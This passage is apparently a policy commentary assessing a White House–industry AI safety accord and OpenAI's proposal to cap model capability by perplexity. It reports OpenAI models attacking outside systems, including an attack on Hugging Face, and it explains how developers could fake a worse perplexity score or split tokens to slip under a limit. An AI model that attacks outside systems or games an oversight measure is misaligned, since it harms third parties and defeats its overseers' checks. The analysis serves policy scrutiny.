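It also lacks details that an auditor would need. Mascellino's account includes no deadline, audit schedule, standard for deciding whether a control works, or duty to publish the results. It also mentions no explicit power to stop a release. The closest it comes to such a power is the duty to fix the problems that auditors find. This partly addresses Miranda Bogen's complaint that outside testers can find flaws without anyone having to correct them. But a company could release a model in March, fix the problem in September and still claim to have kept its word.

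In two of the four layers, the company checks itself, and the day's news illustrated how that can fail. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. Company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing without adequate security checks, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If that is right, OpenAI's staff had done what the second layer requires, but the company lacked someone with the power and the will to act on their warnings. The accord leaves that job to the board committee.

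Signing required very little new from the companies. OpenAI already had a safety committee that could stop a release under its 2025 agreement with California, a stronger power than anything in Mascellino's description of the accord. Anthropic had promised 17 days earlier to admit evaluators. Refusing to sign in front of the president might well have hurt a company more than signing did, so a signature is poor evidence of sincerity.

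The companies' own boards are the main enforcers. Duball reports that the White House announced no mechanism to enforce the commitments. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which handles companies' deceptive claims. A signatory that falsely claimed to have passed an audit could still face a lawsuit, but it would be much harder to sue one that never hired an auditor and never claimed to have hired one.

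Trump defended the accord by saying that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily, and he praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His argument is strange because the accord calls on companies to bring in outside evaluators, and Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests that the difficulty is manageable. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, more modestly called the accord a start.

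Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the danger, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions. Dave Karpf directed his general objection to industry self-policing at Anthropic's essay, but it applies more strongly to the accord. Anthropic at least gave outsiders some access, whereas the accord would let a company choose its own auditor and keep the findings private.

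The accord doesn't depend on rivals or governments acting first. It mentions that the measures could be turned into law, but the companies committed to them whether or not that happens. That is fortunate, because a federal law didn't look close. According to Duball, Trump still opposed one, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that rapid technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete.

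Anthropic has taken the clearest step since the signing. It cited the accord when it announced METR's access in October, though it had already promised that access and would presumably have given it anyway. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A published audit standard would be a useful result, because without one each auditor must decide what counts as a working control.

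By 29 September 2027 all six companies should be able to name an outside auditor and publish at least a summary of its findings. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot study of AI agents in early 2026, so what Nvidia and xAI do will be more informative. If both published an auditor's conclusions by then, including some criticism, the accord would look far more substantial than it does now. If neither had even named an auditor, it would be reasonable to treat the accord as publicity.

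### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

Altman and Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This remark is an opinion about a choice OpenAI doesn't yet face. The rest is a proposal, which OpenAI can keep supporting without slowing down.

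The yardstick, suggested by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Perplexity measures how surprised it is, on average, by the words that actually come next. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* correct words, then

perplexity = [1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)]^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the model's score is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1, so a lower score is better.

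Perplexity is attractive as a yardstick because it is cheap to measure and improves smoothly as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that ten times as much computing power reduced the logarithm of perplexity by about 11%, which would improve a model's perplexity from 7.4 to about 5.9. A company could therefore predict roughly where a model will land before training it, and apply for permission before spending the money. With many other tests, the company learns the result only after training.

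The measure is less helpful for comparing AI with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people did worse at this task than even a small version of GPT-3, a model from 2020 that could do very little of the work people are paid for. AI overtook humans on this measure years ago, and nobody knows how much further it can improve before people can no longer control it. Companies would have to learn from earlier models which levels of perplexity tend to come with which dangerous abilities.

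Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and later co-founded Anthropic, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Much of what perplexity fails to measure comes from reinforcement learning. After a model learns to predict text, its developer gives it tasks, such as repairing software, and rewards it for succeeding. This can make the model much better at long tasks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. If companies had to stop at a perplexity of 6, they could keep improving their models by using the rest of their computing power for reinforcement learning, the stage of training OpenAI suspended in August. A model's perplexity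 is also the same whether a company runs one copy or hundreds, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

A limit would be easy to game because companies would want a bad score, which anyone can fake, instead of the good score they normally want. Faking a good score is hard because the model has to predict text it has never seen. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 80% has a perplexity of 1.25. If its developer blends each prediction half and half with almost random guesses, that probability drops to about 40% and the perplexity doubles to 2.5. The correct word is still the model's first choice every time, so the model is as capable as before.

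Companies could also lower their perplexity by splitting words into smaller pieces. Suppose a model gives a long word a probability of 1/64. If the model treats the word as one unit, the perplexity is 64. If it splits the word into three pieces, each with a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, though the model predicts the word equally well. Measuring per character solves that problem. An evaluator with access to the original model and a secret collection of texts could detect most of the other tricks. OpenAI's proposal would therefore work much better if every company had evaluators like those Anthropic has let in.

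Perplexity is defensible as a tripwire. Altman and Brockman want each limit to trigger a check on safeguards, and a crude measure is good enough for that if it triggers the check early. California's SB 53 uses computing power in a similar way, to decide which models its main duties cover. But this defense doesn't easily answer Kaplan's argument about reinforcement learning, because a model could become dangerous without ever reaching the tripwire. Companies could test how serious this problem is by taking several models with the same perplexity but different amounts of reinforcement learning, and comparing their performance on long tasks and hacking. If the models' abilities varied widely, companies would need a second measure. Kaplan's company would be subject to any limit, which is another reason to run the test instead of taking either side's word.

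OpenAI gave up almost nothing by making the proposal. Real limits could force it to give up a great deal, especially since it still wants to automate AI research, but it would accept them only together with its rivals. Brockman donated to Leading the Future, which opposes state regulation of AI. That doesn't strictly contradict wanting an agreement among companies, but his support for limits would be more persuasive if he also backed laws to enforce them.

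The proposed limits cannot be enforced yet because nobody has agreed on them. The proposal depends on rivals' consent, a measure they all trust, and the government's willingness to let competitors restrict their own products, which antitrust law might forbid. Rivals that did not join could continue without the limits, and the companies that did join would have to decide whether this released them from the agreement.

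Kaplan's reply is nevertheless promising. It came within four days, and Anthropic disclosed its own numbers, so the companies now have something concrete to argue about. OpenAI could show it is serious by choosing a figure that its next major model will not pass until an outside evaluator has approved the safeguards, and by keeping to it for a fixed period while negotiations continue. If it has done that by 30 November 2027, or has signed with at least one leading rival a text that includes a number and names a judge, its proposal will deserve much more confidence. If it has released several stronger models by then and is still calling for limits that apply to nobody, those calls will deserve very little weight.
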